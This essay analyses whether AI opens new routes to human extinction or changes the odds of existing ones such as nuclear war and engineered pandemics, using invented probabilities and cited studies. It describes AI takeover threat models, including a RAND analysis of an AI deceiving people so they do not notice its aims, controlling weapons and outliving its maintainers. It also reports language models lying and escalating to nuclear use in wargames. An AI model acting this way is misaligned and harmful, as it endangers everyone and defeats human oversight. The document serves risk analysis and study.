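# Does AI add new routes to human extinction or change the odds of existing ones?

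## The question, and how extinction risk adds up

Human extinction is the death of every human being. It could have a natural cause, such as the impact of a very large asteroid, or a human-made one, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Many of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could also cause extinction, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have all said publicly that it might. Others hope AI will make humanity safer, for instance by helping nuclear powers disarm.

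These hopes and fears do not contradict each other, which makes it easy to confuse two questions. One is whether AI creates new ways for humanity to die out. The other is whether AI raises or lowers the total chance of extinction, most of which might come from dangers that already exist.

Both questions came up in a short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum for discussing reasoning and AI. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post first titled "Is taking extinction risk reasonable?", argues that a society which keeps accepting gambles with extinction will eventually lose one. A commenter objected to the original title because paths to extinction already exist, and it is unclear whether AI will make them more or less likely, or by how much. In the commenter's view, AI "merely" changes the likelihood, and perhaps the severity, of those paths rather than bringing a risk of extinction.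 The author appreciated the correction, changed the title and agreed that the better question might be whether it is reasonable to increase the probability of extinction.

The author then partly retracted this, saying that some paths to extinction probably open only once a machine surpasses human intelligence. Chess engines use strategies that no human player had thought of, and a machine might likewise find ways of wiping out humanity that nobody has imagined. Some methods might also require a superior intelligence to carry out. The author's example starts with a machine breaking into many well-defended servers in short succession, faster than the best human hackers could, to shut down a large part of the internet.

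The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because the rules of chess guarantee that there are checkmates for a stronger player to find, while the physical world may not contain any ways of killing everyone that humans have missed. The post does also note that humanity has wiped out many less intelligent species without trying, by means those species could not have foreseen. In the server example, losing much of the internet would also mean losing payments and food deliveries, and a great many people might die, but nothing in the example would kill the rest.

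### Routes, new and changed

A *route* to extinction is a chain of events that runs from an initial cause to the death of the last survivors. A war or a plague could kill billions and still leave people alive on islands, in submarines or on remote farms. Such a chain of events counts as a route only if something kills those people too.

A *new route* is one that nobody could complete, or that had negligible probability, without AI. A *changed route* exists without AI, but AI raises or lowers its probability. The LessWrong commenter was talking about changed routes, and the author's reply was about new ones.

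The number of new routes AI opens depends partly on how finely one describes them. An engineered pandemic is a route that exists without AI, since a state with good laboratories might already attempt one, so AI can only change its probability. But an engineered pandemic that one untrained person sets off alone may well be a route that was closed before. The deaths are the same under either description, which is a good reason not to base a decision on a count of new routes. The distinction is still useful because existing routes usually have defences that can be strengthened, such as disease surveillance or arms control, while a new route may have none.

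Severity, which the commenter also mentioned, needs no separate treatment because extinction has no degrees. If AI makes a pandemic deadlier, we can count that as an increase in the probability that the pandemic ends in extinction.

Extinction also differs from collapse, in which states and economies fail but people survive, and from a permanent loss of control, in which people survive but AI systems decide what happens to them. Much of the literature uses a wider term, *existential catastrophe*, which covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The forum post *What is existential security?* explains that this destruction could be extinction, or a collapse or dystopia from which humanity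 could never recover.

The wider term, existential catastrophe, is harder to define. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers disagree about what makes an event an existential catastrophe and don't always make their meaning clear. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object more deeply that the dominant approach defines the risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and measures that value by utilitarian and other assumptions that most people do not share. Extinction in the strict sense avoids this dispute because it depends only on whether anyone is alive. Critch and Krueger (2020) chose it as the subject of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* largely because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. However, focusing on extinction leaves out futures in which humanity survives but would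 rather have died out.

### Net effect and baseline

Whether AI raises or lowers the total is a question about a difference between two probabilities:

net effect = P(E | AI) − P(E | baseline)

E stands for extinction from any cause over a stated period. P(E | AI) is its probability in a world with AI, and P(E | baseline) is its probability in the comparison world. If P(E | AI) is higher than P(E | baseline), AI adds to the danger.

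The right baseline for judging AI as a whole is a world without it, but hardly anyone gets to choose that world. A government considering a pause is choosing between AI now and AI later, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that delay could raise or lower the risk. Delay gives researchers more time to work out how to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend, but it also leaves humanity without AI's help for longer against other dangers, including future ones from synthetic biology.

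For a single company, the alternative is different again, because its rivals will probably build the technology if it stops, as another comment on the LessWrong post points out. Compared with a rival's equally dangerous system, the company's own system has no net effect, even if either system would be a disaster compared with no AI at all. A company's spokesman and its critic can therefore both be right about the net effect, yet each think the other is missing the point, because neither has said which baseline they are using.

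The comparison is causal, though writing it as a pair of conditional probabilities can obscure this. Ord draws the relevant distinction for climate change. People lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would have been. Evidence that the temperature would respond less to emissions than scientists had feared showed only that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, if a country built an enormously powerful AI system in the middle of an arms race, a sensible observer who heard the news would raise their estimate of nuclear war, but part of the rise would come from learning how bad the arms race is. If the arms race would have been just as bad without AI, that part does not belong in AI's net effect. Estimating the net effect therefore requires comparing worlds that are alike until AI arrives in one of them.

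### Adding the routes up

Suppose that several routes are independent, so that the completion of one has no bearing on the others, and that each has some probability over the period: p₁ for one route, p₂ for the next, and so on up to pₙ. Humanity survives the period only if it survives every route. The chance of survival is therefore a product:

P(survival) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The total extinction probability is 1 minus that product. It is slightly less than the sum of the routes' extinction probabilities, because the sum double-counts cases in which two routes would each have been enough.

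The following table uses invented numbers, only to show how the arithmetic works. They cover one century, and "takeover" means a route in which AI systems seize control and everyone dies as a result.

| Invented probabilities over a century | No AI | Harmful AI | Protective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| All else | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Takeover | none | 5% | 1% |
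| Total | about 3.2% | about 9.1% | about 2.2% |

Without AI, the chance of survival is 0.97 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.968. With harmful AI it is 0.96 × 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.95, or 0.909. With protective AI it is 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.99, or 0.978. Compared with no AI, harmful AI raises extinction risk by about 5.9 percentage points and protective AI lowers it by about 1.0.

In the world with protective AI, humanity faces a new way of dying out but is still safer overall. The total risk can also rise without a new route. If we remove the takeover line from the world with harmful AI, the total is still about 4.3%, more than a percentage point above the baseline, because pandemics and nuclear war have become more dangerous. So we can't infer whether AI raises the total risk from whether it adds a new route, or vice versa.

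If AI cuts the pandemic risk from 3% to 1% and leaves nuclear war and the other existing risks unchanged, the total risk is below the baseline as long as the takeover probability is under about 2%. In the world with harmful AI, the total is above the baseline even if the takeover probability is zero.

Someone who asked for "the risk of extinction from AI" would probably hear 5% in one of these worlds and 1% in the other. Each figure is a *cause-labelled probability*, the chance of an extinction that people would attribute to one named cause. In the world with harmful AI, the figure understates AI's effect by nearly a percentage point because it leaves out the extra pandemics and wars. In the world with protective AI, the figure is positive even though AI reduces the risk of extinction overall.

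AI can lower extinction risk from other sources by at most the baseline total, which is 3.2 points in the invented example. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the real risk of literal extinction from anything other than very capable AI is vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. The nearest other cause the commenter could imagine was a kind of advanced biotechnology that is not yet on the horizon and is probably many decades away without AI. If the commenter is right, AI can prevent almost no extinction risk over those decades, and even a small chance of AI takeover means that AI increases the risk overall.

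Critch and Krueger argue that the natural part of the baseline is small. They use Laplace's law of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as 1/(n + 2) after n trials in which it has not happened. Humanity has survived the last hundred centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next one is 1/102, a little under 1%. They regard this as a high upper bound. Applying the same rule to the roughly three thousand centuries since the species appeared gives about 0.03%. (Survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one would be alive to observe an extinction.) Critch and Krueger conclude that if humanity dies out within the next century, human activities will almost certainly have triggered it, and the possibilities they list include bioterrorism, climate change, nuclear winter and AI. The disagreement over how much extinction risk AI could prevent is therefore nearly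 all about human-made dangers, which have no comparably long record from which to estimate the odds.

Real routes to extinction are not independent, and dependence affects the total risk in two opposing ways. For given probabilities, the total is smaller when routes tend to occur together. Two routes with a probability of 10% each give a total of 19% if they are independent, 10% if they only ever occur together, and 20% if they never do. But one disaster can also raise the probability of another route, which increases the total. For example, a nuclear war that wrecks hospitals and governments makes any later pandemic more dangerous. People who worry that risks compound usually have this second effect in mind.

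### Yearly risks and one-off risks

Every figure in the table covers a century, and the choice of period matters. A *state risk* threatens humanity for as long as a situation lasts. For example, each year that nuclear arsenals exist brings another chance of nuclear war. A *transition risk*, or step risk, is one that humanity faces once, in passing from one situation to another. AI would be a transition risk if most of its danger lay in the first years after its arrival. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) sorts historical comparisons for AI along similar lines, distinguishing the yearly chance of an extinction-level asteroid from the chance that a given asteroid strike would kill everyone.

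A state risk with a constant yearly probability r gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ over n years. If r is 0.1%, another invented figure, the total is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Any constant yearly risk, however low, makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough period. For this reason, *What is existential security?* says that a safe world's yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable.

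State and transition risks therefore respond differently to a change of period, so the choice of period can determine whether AI raises or lowers the total. Suppose that the existing risks in the table build up evenly over the century and that the takeover risk falls entirely in the first few years. Over the whole century, protective AI lowers the total by one point, as before. Over the first ten years, it raises the total by 0.8 points, from about 0.3% to about 1.1%, because all of the takeover risk falls in that decade. A claim about the net effect is incomplete unless it gives both a period and a baseline.

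### The fault tree

Safety engineers draw this as a fault tree. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and the failures that could lead to it below. Gates connect the levels. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any one of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. Engineers use the finished tree to find minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event but would not be if any one failure were removed.

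With extinction at the top, the uppermost gate is an OR gate, since one completed route is enough. Each route below it is an AND gate, which requires all of that route's failures to happen. A pandemic that kills everyone might need four failures: someone acquires the means to make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, the pathogen gets out, defences fail to stop it, and no isolated group survives. The probability of the route is the probability of the first failure multiplied by the probability of each later one, given that the earlier ones have happened. With invented values of 50%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the product is 3%, the baseline figure from the table.

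AI can change this tree in two ways. First, it can change the probability of failures that are already there. If AI raises the chance of a release from 30% to 40%, the pandemic route goes from 3% to 4%. If AI improves detection and vaccines so much that defences fail in about 13% of cases instead of 40%, the route falls to 1%. Second, AI can add a combination of failures that is enough to cause extinction without any of the old ones. Takeover is such a combination: a sufficiently capable system exists, it pursues aims that its makers did not intend, people fail to contain it, and it kills everyone or lets everyone die. This does not require a pathogen to escape or a missile to be launched, though the system might use either.

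The same failure can also appear under several gates. "Governments fail to act together in an emergency" belongs under pandemic and takeover, and probably under nuclear war as well. If AI made governments better or worse at acting together, it would lower or raise the probability of all these routes without adding a new one. The assumption of independence is most clearly wrong here. Critch and Krueger argue that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to become a source of existential risk, and that safe, powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent other catastrophes. These claims are compatible because they concern different failures on the tree.

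The tree cannot include routes that nobody has thought of, and the LessWrong post was about exactly those routes. If the probabilities in the tree are correct, the total calculated from them is a lower bound, since any missing route can only add to it. But the probabilities may be too high if people have overlooked some defence.

### One outcome, several causes

The top of the tree gives the probability of an outcome, and the branches show how it could come about. Another forum post, *Existential Risk is a single category*, argues for this separation. People speak of "existential risk from nuclear war" or "existential risk from artificial intelligence", but an existential risk is the probability of a set of outcomes, and no definition of those outcomes refers to a cause. The post's example is a nuclear war that leads to a partial collapse of civilisation, after which an extremist group ends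 the world with an engineered virus. The author thinks that the question of whether this was an existential risk from nuclear weapons or from bioterrorism has no well-defined answer and does not matter. The important question, on this view, is how much each factor contributes to existential risk of any form.

The argument applies equally to extinction, and it matters for practical decisions. The post gives the example of someone who wants to know how much good it does to slow climate change. The usual framing leads them to estimate the chance that climate change will be the recognisable main cause of humanity's end. They may find this very unlikely and dismiss the issue. But if climate change makes wars more likely, and wars make a deliberate pandemic more likely, then most of its effect comes through deaths that nobody would attribute to the climate. Such effects can be large even if they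 are called "second-order".

In the comments, a reader objected that science works by isolating factors, and that direct effects are much easier to reason about. The same reader added that a measure that cuts emissions but slows economic growth might make things worse, because richer societies cope better with the loss of buildings and farmland. The author replied that this example shows why indirect effects matter, since someone who looks only at the risk from climate change could correctly conclude that the measure reduces it and never notice that the total risk has gone up. The author added that one can still isolate factors, as long as one doesn't ignore part of a factor's effect. The reader replied that anyone who looks more than fifty years ahead and believes they have left no effects out is deluding themselves.

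The author is right about which quantity matters, but nobody can compute it in full, as the reader points out. For AI, it makes sense to study one branch at a time, because evidence is available at that level, and then to check whether a measure that helps on one branch does harm on another. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* similarly recommends considering risks in general in relation to each other, because measures against one risk can increase another and every measure uses up resources. The reader's warning suggests some modesty about the indirect effects, since a careful estimate for one branch may be worth more than a total that rests on guesses about six.

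Ord's work offers a middle way between the single branch and the unmanageable whole. In *The Precipice* he calls anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor, and the reference entry *Existential risk factor* pairs this with the security factor, which decreases it. Great-power war is one of his main examples. One need not believe that such a war would itself finish humanity off in order to believe that the century would be a good deal safer without the prospect of it. Ord took the idea from research on the global burden of disease, in which scientists divide ill health by cause, into cancer, heart attacks and so on, but also work out how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. The measure of a factor's contribution has the same form:

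contribution of F = P(X | F as things stand) − P(X | F eliminated)

X is existential catastrophe and F is the factor. If X is instead extinction and F is AI, the contribution is the net effect of AI against a baseline of no AI. It is useful to reserve "risk factor" for conditions that raise the chance of extinction through other dangers without being routes themselves, as great-power war does if it leaves survivors who are then easier to kill. AI doesn't fit entirely within that category because it can also be a route. In the invented world with harmful AI, it raises the risk from pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk factor would, and also adds a route of its own. In the world with protective AI, it adds that route too but lowers the total risk of extinction, so its contribution is negative.

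The contributions of different factors need not add up to the total risk. Suppose the earlier example, a nuclear war that ends in an engineered virus, is the only route to extinction and has an invented probability of 1%. Eliminating either nuclear weapons or engineered viruses would remove the whole 1%, because the chain needs both. Each factor therefore contributes one percentage point, and the contributions sum to two points even though the total risk is one. A chart that divides extinction risk by cause, with slices that sum to the whole, would have to assign the point to one factor or split it by some convention.

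## Nuclear war: an existing route that AI could make more or less likely

Governments have been able to fight a nuclear war for more than seventy years without any help from AI. If such a war could kill everyone, it is an existing route to extinction, and AI can only make it more or less likely. The route has five steps. A crisis breaks out between nuclear powers, a leader decides to launch, the first strike grows into a large exchange, smoke from burning cities darkens the sky and ruins harvests, and the last survivors die. Its probability is a product, like that of any AND gate, and each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

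P(route) = P(crisis) × P(launch) × P(large exchange) × P(climate effects) × P(no survivors)

Most debate about AI concerns the first two factors, but the last one largely determines how much nuclear war adds to extinction risk.

### Crisis and launch

AI could help start a crisis by spreading false information, such as a convincing fake recording of a general ordering an attack. It could also sharpen the rivalry between countries that each fear the other will get powerful AI first. But *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Its reasons are that leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management channels limit the risk further. This is a good argument as long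 as AI leaves those restraints in place. The more serious worry is that AI might weaken them, which it could do in several ways once a crisis has begun.

AI could change the odds of nuclear war through its use in early-warning systems. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An AI system trained on years of satellite data might have recognised the reflection, so that Petrov never had to make the decision. But such a system learns from examples, and nobody has satellite data from a real nuclear attack, so it is hard to know how far to trust it during one.

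AI could also have made Petrov's job harder by merging the satellite's mistake with other data into a single, coherent picture of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as warning that this kind of merging "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. An officer who sees only a summary has less to question than Petrov, who could doubt the satellite because he knew what it had and had not reported.

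AI's effect on how long leaders have to decide is equally uncertain. If AI does ten minutes of analysis in one, a leader gains nine minutes to think, unless the other side's forces speed up too. In that case, both sides may have less time than before, which would give each a reason to leave more of the work to machines.

AI might also make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, by sifting sonar recordings and satellite images. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's belief that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, which is why countries put missiles on submarines and trucks. A leader who believes the enemy can find these weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, before losing them. This is true even if the belief is mistaken, so an exaggerated rumour of a breakthrough could be dangerous.

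The same software could help verify treaties by counting launchers in satellite images or detecting undeclared construction. Governments are more willing to give up weapons when they can catch a rival cheating. Smaller arsenals would also lower the later factors in the product, because there would be fewer warheads to explode. But a program that counts a rival's mobile missiles also shows where they are. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urges the nuclear powers to make sure that AI makes the world safer. Whether this software does so would depend mostly on who has it and what they have agreed to do with it.

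### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

Nuclear powers' statements on human control differ in how much they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. The word "informing" extends the promise to the advice and analysis that come before a decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control in November 2024, but only over the decision itself. A Chinese white paper of 2025 adds that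 all relevant weapons systems should be under human control. Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it had earlier opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. India said in February 2026 that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear power to endorse it.

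These are national statements rather than a treaty. As of July 2026, there were no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle. The Arms Control Association considers the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The American definition of a human in the loop, from 2012, shows why. It requires a human operator to select the targets and authorise the attack, so a president who approves a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles meets the definition.

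### Language models in simulated crises

If humans keep the final decision, much depends on the advice they get. Several research groups have studied what language models would advise, or what the models would do if they were in charge.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these experiments, used single questions to test eight language models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had to recommend one of five actions to a country: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every model each question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers across all 151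 scenarios.

Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Anthropic's Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may not be a fault, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some plan to threaten nuclear use early.

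The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced a different answer. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and most often chose not to escalate, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

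GLM and Gemini also declined to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of their answers when the only options were to cooperate or not. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions. Part of the apparent opposition to treaties may therefore come from the two-option format.

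Models behaved far more aggressively when they had to play out a whole crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear superpowers against each other in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie.

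The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic strikes in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Only one case was a deliberate choice, which Gemini made by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of a first strike. The other two came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents and unauthorised actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule escalated both to all-out nuclear war.

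Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its matches against the other models. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenario's story. Still, real nuclear crises tend to have deadlines, and a model that seems safe when tested without one may not be safe under time pressure.

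Models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers in one experiment but resorted to it in 95% of games in the other, partly because each game involved many choices. An average game lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each, for a total of roughly 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the models and from the games themselves, in which each side reacts to the other's escalation, accidents increase the violence, and one side has to win. In one scenario, the rising power was even told that its opportunity might not come again.

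Earlier experiments had similar results and similar weaknesses. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in wargames between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. This comparison is valuable because the two 2026 experiments had no human players, but the simulation did not include nuclear options.

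These experiments show that a model's advice can change with the wording, the deadline or simply another run, but they don't measure how much AI would change the probability of a launch. In a real command, a model's answer would pass through analysts, officers and a leader who might ignore it, and who would have a family and a country to lose. The models would also have different instructions and data, and developers replace them every few months. To learn whether such advice makes war more likely, researchers would need to give it to some human decision-makers in a simulated crisis, withhold it from others, and compare what they do. Jensen and colleagues list research on how people and models work together among the next steps.

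### After the first launch

Once someone has used a nuclear weapon, the war might stop there or grow into a large nuclear exchange. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, argues that even the smallest use is not guaranteed to stay limited. AI could make escalation more likely by speeding up retaliation, or less likely by helping a government see quickly that a strike was small or accidental.

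AI has less influence over the climate effects of a nuclear war, which depend mainly on how many weapons explode, where they explode, and how much burns. Climate scientists disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere and how badly harvests would fail. If survivors still had the electricity to run AI, it might help them grow and distribute food.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and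 widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND researchers considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear launch. A government might deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions. AI might deceive leaders, either with messages that make a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or AI might take control of the weapons without permission, most likely by breaking into computer systems. The team could not find a plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction in any of these cases.

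Their argument holds even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even if AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody knows how little ash would be enough to kill everyone. But extinction would require every surviving group to die out, including those that live by fishing or far from any target, and a few years of darkness would be unlikely to kill them all.

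The team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. However, the researchers thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could be used to spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them too. The researchers did not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

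The team concluded that AI could not cause extinction by speeding up ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that the world produces each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but The Sociable reports that they found it unclear what AI would contribute. If people could make and release enough of these gases without AI, this is an existing route, and AI would change its probability only by making the production easier to organise or hide.

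The team identified four things an AI system would need to succeed by any of these means. It would need to aim to cause extinction, control physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing. It would also need to keep running without human maintainers, because it could not finish off the survivors if the power stations failed when their staff died. The team thought that a system lacking any one of these would fail, but that someone might plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

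Most of the nuclear dangers described so far don't meet the first requirement. A false alarm or bad advice might start a war, but neither involves an aim of killing everyone, and nothing would then pursue the survivors. An AI system that started a war on purpose would be different, and that case belongs under AI takeover.

The study tests only three known methods, so it cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of. The team also recognised that methods might work better together. For example, a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons destroyed the remaining population centres.

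### A large rise in a small risk

The five factors can be collapsed into two:

extinction risk from nuclear war = P(nuclear war) × P(extinction | nuclear war)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a large nuclear war over the next century is 10% without AI, and that one such war in a hundred would kill everyone. The risk of extinction from nuclear war is then 0.1%, the figure without AI in the earlier table. If AI doubles the chance of war to 20%, the extinction risk rises to 0.2%. That adds only 0.1 percentage points, the same as an increase in the table's pandemic risk from 3% to 3.1%.

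The effect on expected deaths is much larger. If a large nuclear war would kill two billion people on average, an extra 10% chance of one adds 200 million expected deaths. That is reason enough to keep unreliable advice and false alarms out of nuclear command, whatever the risk of extinction.

By the same arithmetic, preventing nuclear war would lower extinction risk only slightly. If better warning systems and treaties halved the chance of war to 5%, they would save 100 million lives in expectation but lower extinction risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Even if AI abolished nuclear war, extinction risk would fall by 0.1 points, which is a tenth of the takeover risk in the earlier example of protective AI. If AI is to lower the total risk of extinction, it will have to do so mainly by reducing other dangers.

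This all depends on the chance that a large nuclear war would lead to extinction. If that chance were one in ten, doubling the chance of war would add a percentage point to the risk of extinction. The direct effects of the weapons give little reason to think the chance is that high, but the RAND team points out that a smaller, poorer humanity would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A pandemic, however, would spread less easily to survivors who were few and far apart.

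## Engineered pandemics: an existing route with more people able to use it

An engineered pandemic is a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war because a disease can spread to people whom nobody would target with a missile. The RAND researchers could not rule it out. This route already exists without AI. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes how state weapons programmes used the best science of their day to design agents that did not exist in nature, including some Soviet agents that were more virulent or harder to treat. The paper found no evidence that any state had directly tried to make a weapon that could end humanity, but it says that in less stable times, deterrence could give a state a reason to try.

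Leaving accidents aside, the yearly risk from this route is roughly a product of three factors:

yearly extinction risk ≈ attempts per year × P(success) × P(extinction | success)

An attempt counts as successful here if it starts a pandemic. AI could raise any of the three factors, and better defences could lower the last two.

### More attempts, better odds, worse agents

AI could lead to more attempts by making an attack feasible for people who would otherwise have given up. Anthropic points out that materials and equipment are becoming less of an obstacle, and that AI models further lower the barriers to information and know-how. But very few people want to start a pandemic, which limits how many attempts AI could add.

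AI could also make each attempt more likely to succeed, including attempts by trained people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could let more people use specialised biological design software and also "raise the ceiling" for experts, who could try far more designs than before.

The remaining possibility is that AI helps someone make an agent worse than anyone could have made before. That would raise the last factor, which matters most for extinction. Natural diseases have always left survivors, so a novice who used AI to recreate a known one might kill millions of people and still barely threaten the species. More attempts and better odds of success add much to extinction risk only if the agent could kill nearly everyone. Most of the evidence on AI and biology comes from novices following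 established procedures, so it is far more relevant to the risk of outbreaks than to the risk of extinction.

### When a worse agent counts as a new route

If AI leads to more attempts to cause a pandemic, or makes each attempt more likely to succeed, it only changes the odds of an existing route to extinction. It might open a new route by helping someone make a more dangerous pathogen, but that route would be new only if nobody could have made the pathogen without AI. That is hard to establish, because the Soviet biological weapons programme made substantial progress without AI.

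Whether AI adds a new route or changes an existing one also depends on the period considered. If human researchers would need forty years to work out how to make a particular pathogen, and AI lets them do it in five, then AI adds a new route over the next decade. Over the next century, it only changes a route that would have existed anyway, by opening it earlier.

It can also be unclear how much of the work to credit to AI. GovAI mentions early cases in which AI directs the experiments and people do the physical work. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped compose a complete, working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people, so the result doesn't show whether AI could help design a human disease more dangerous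 than those nature and state laboratories have already produced.

The distinction again affects which defences are needed, because stockpiled vaccines and lists of dangerous DNA sequences protect mainly against known agents. An unfamiliar agent would call for protection that doesn't depend on recognising it, such as cleaner indoor air and better masks.

### Why uplift needs a comparison group

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools otherwise available. A beginner who completes a difficult laboratory task with a chatbot doesn't necessarily demonstrate uplift, because they might have managed with a search engine and some videos. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that has everything except the AI. They also need to assign people to the groups at random, so that the keener or more skilled ones don't all end up in the same group.

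Without a control group, results are hard to interpret. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says that novices in the institute's internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Both findings could hold even if the model gave no help. Some novices might have succeeded anyway, and diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

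The institute did have a comparison group when it asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions. People with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as people with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so AI users were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have.

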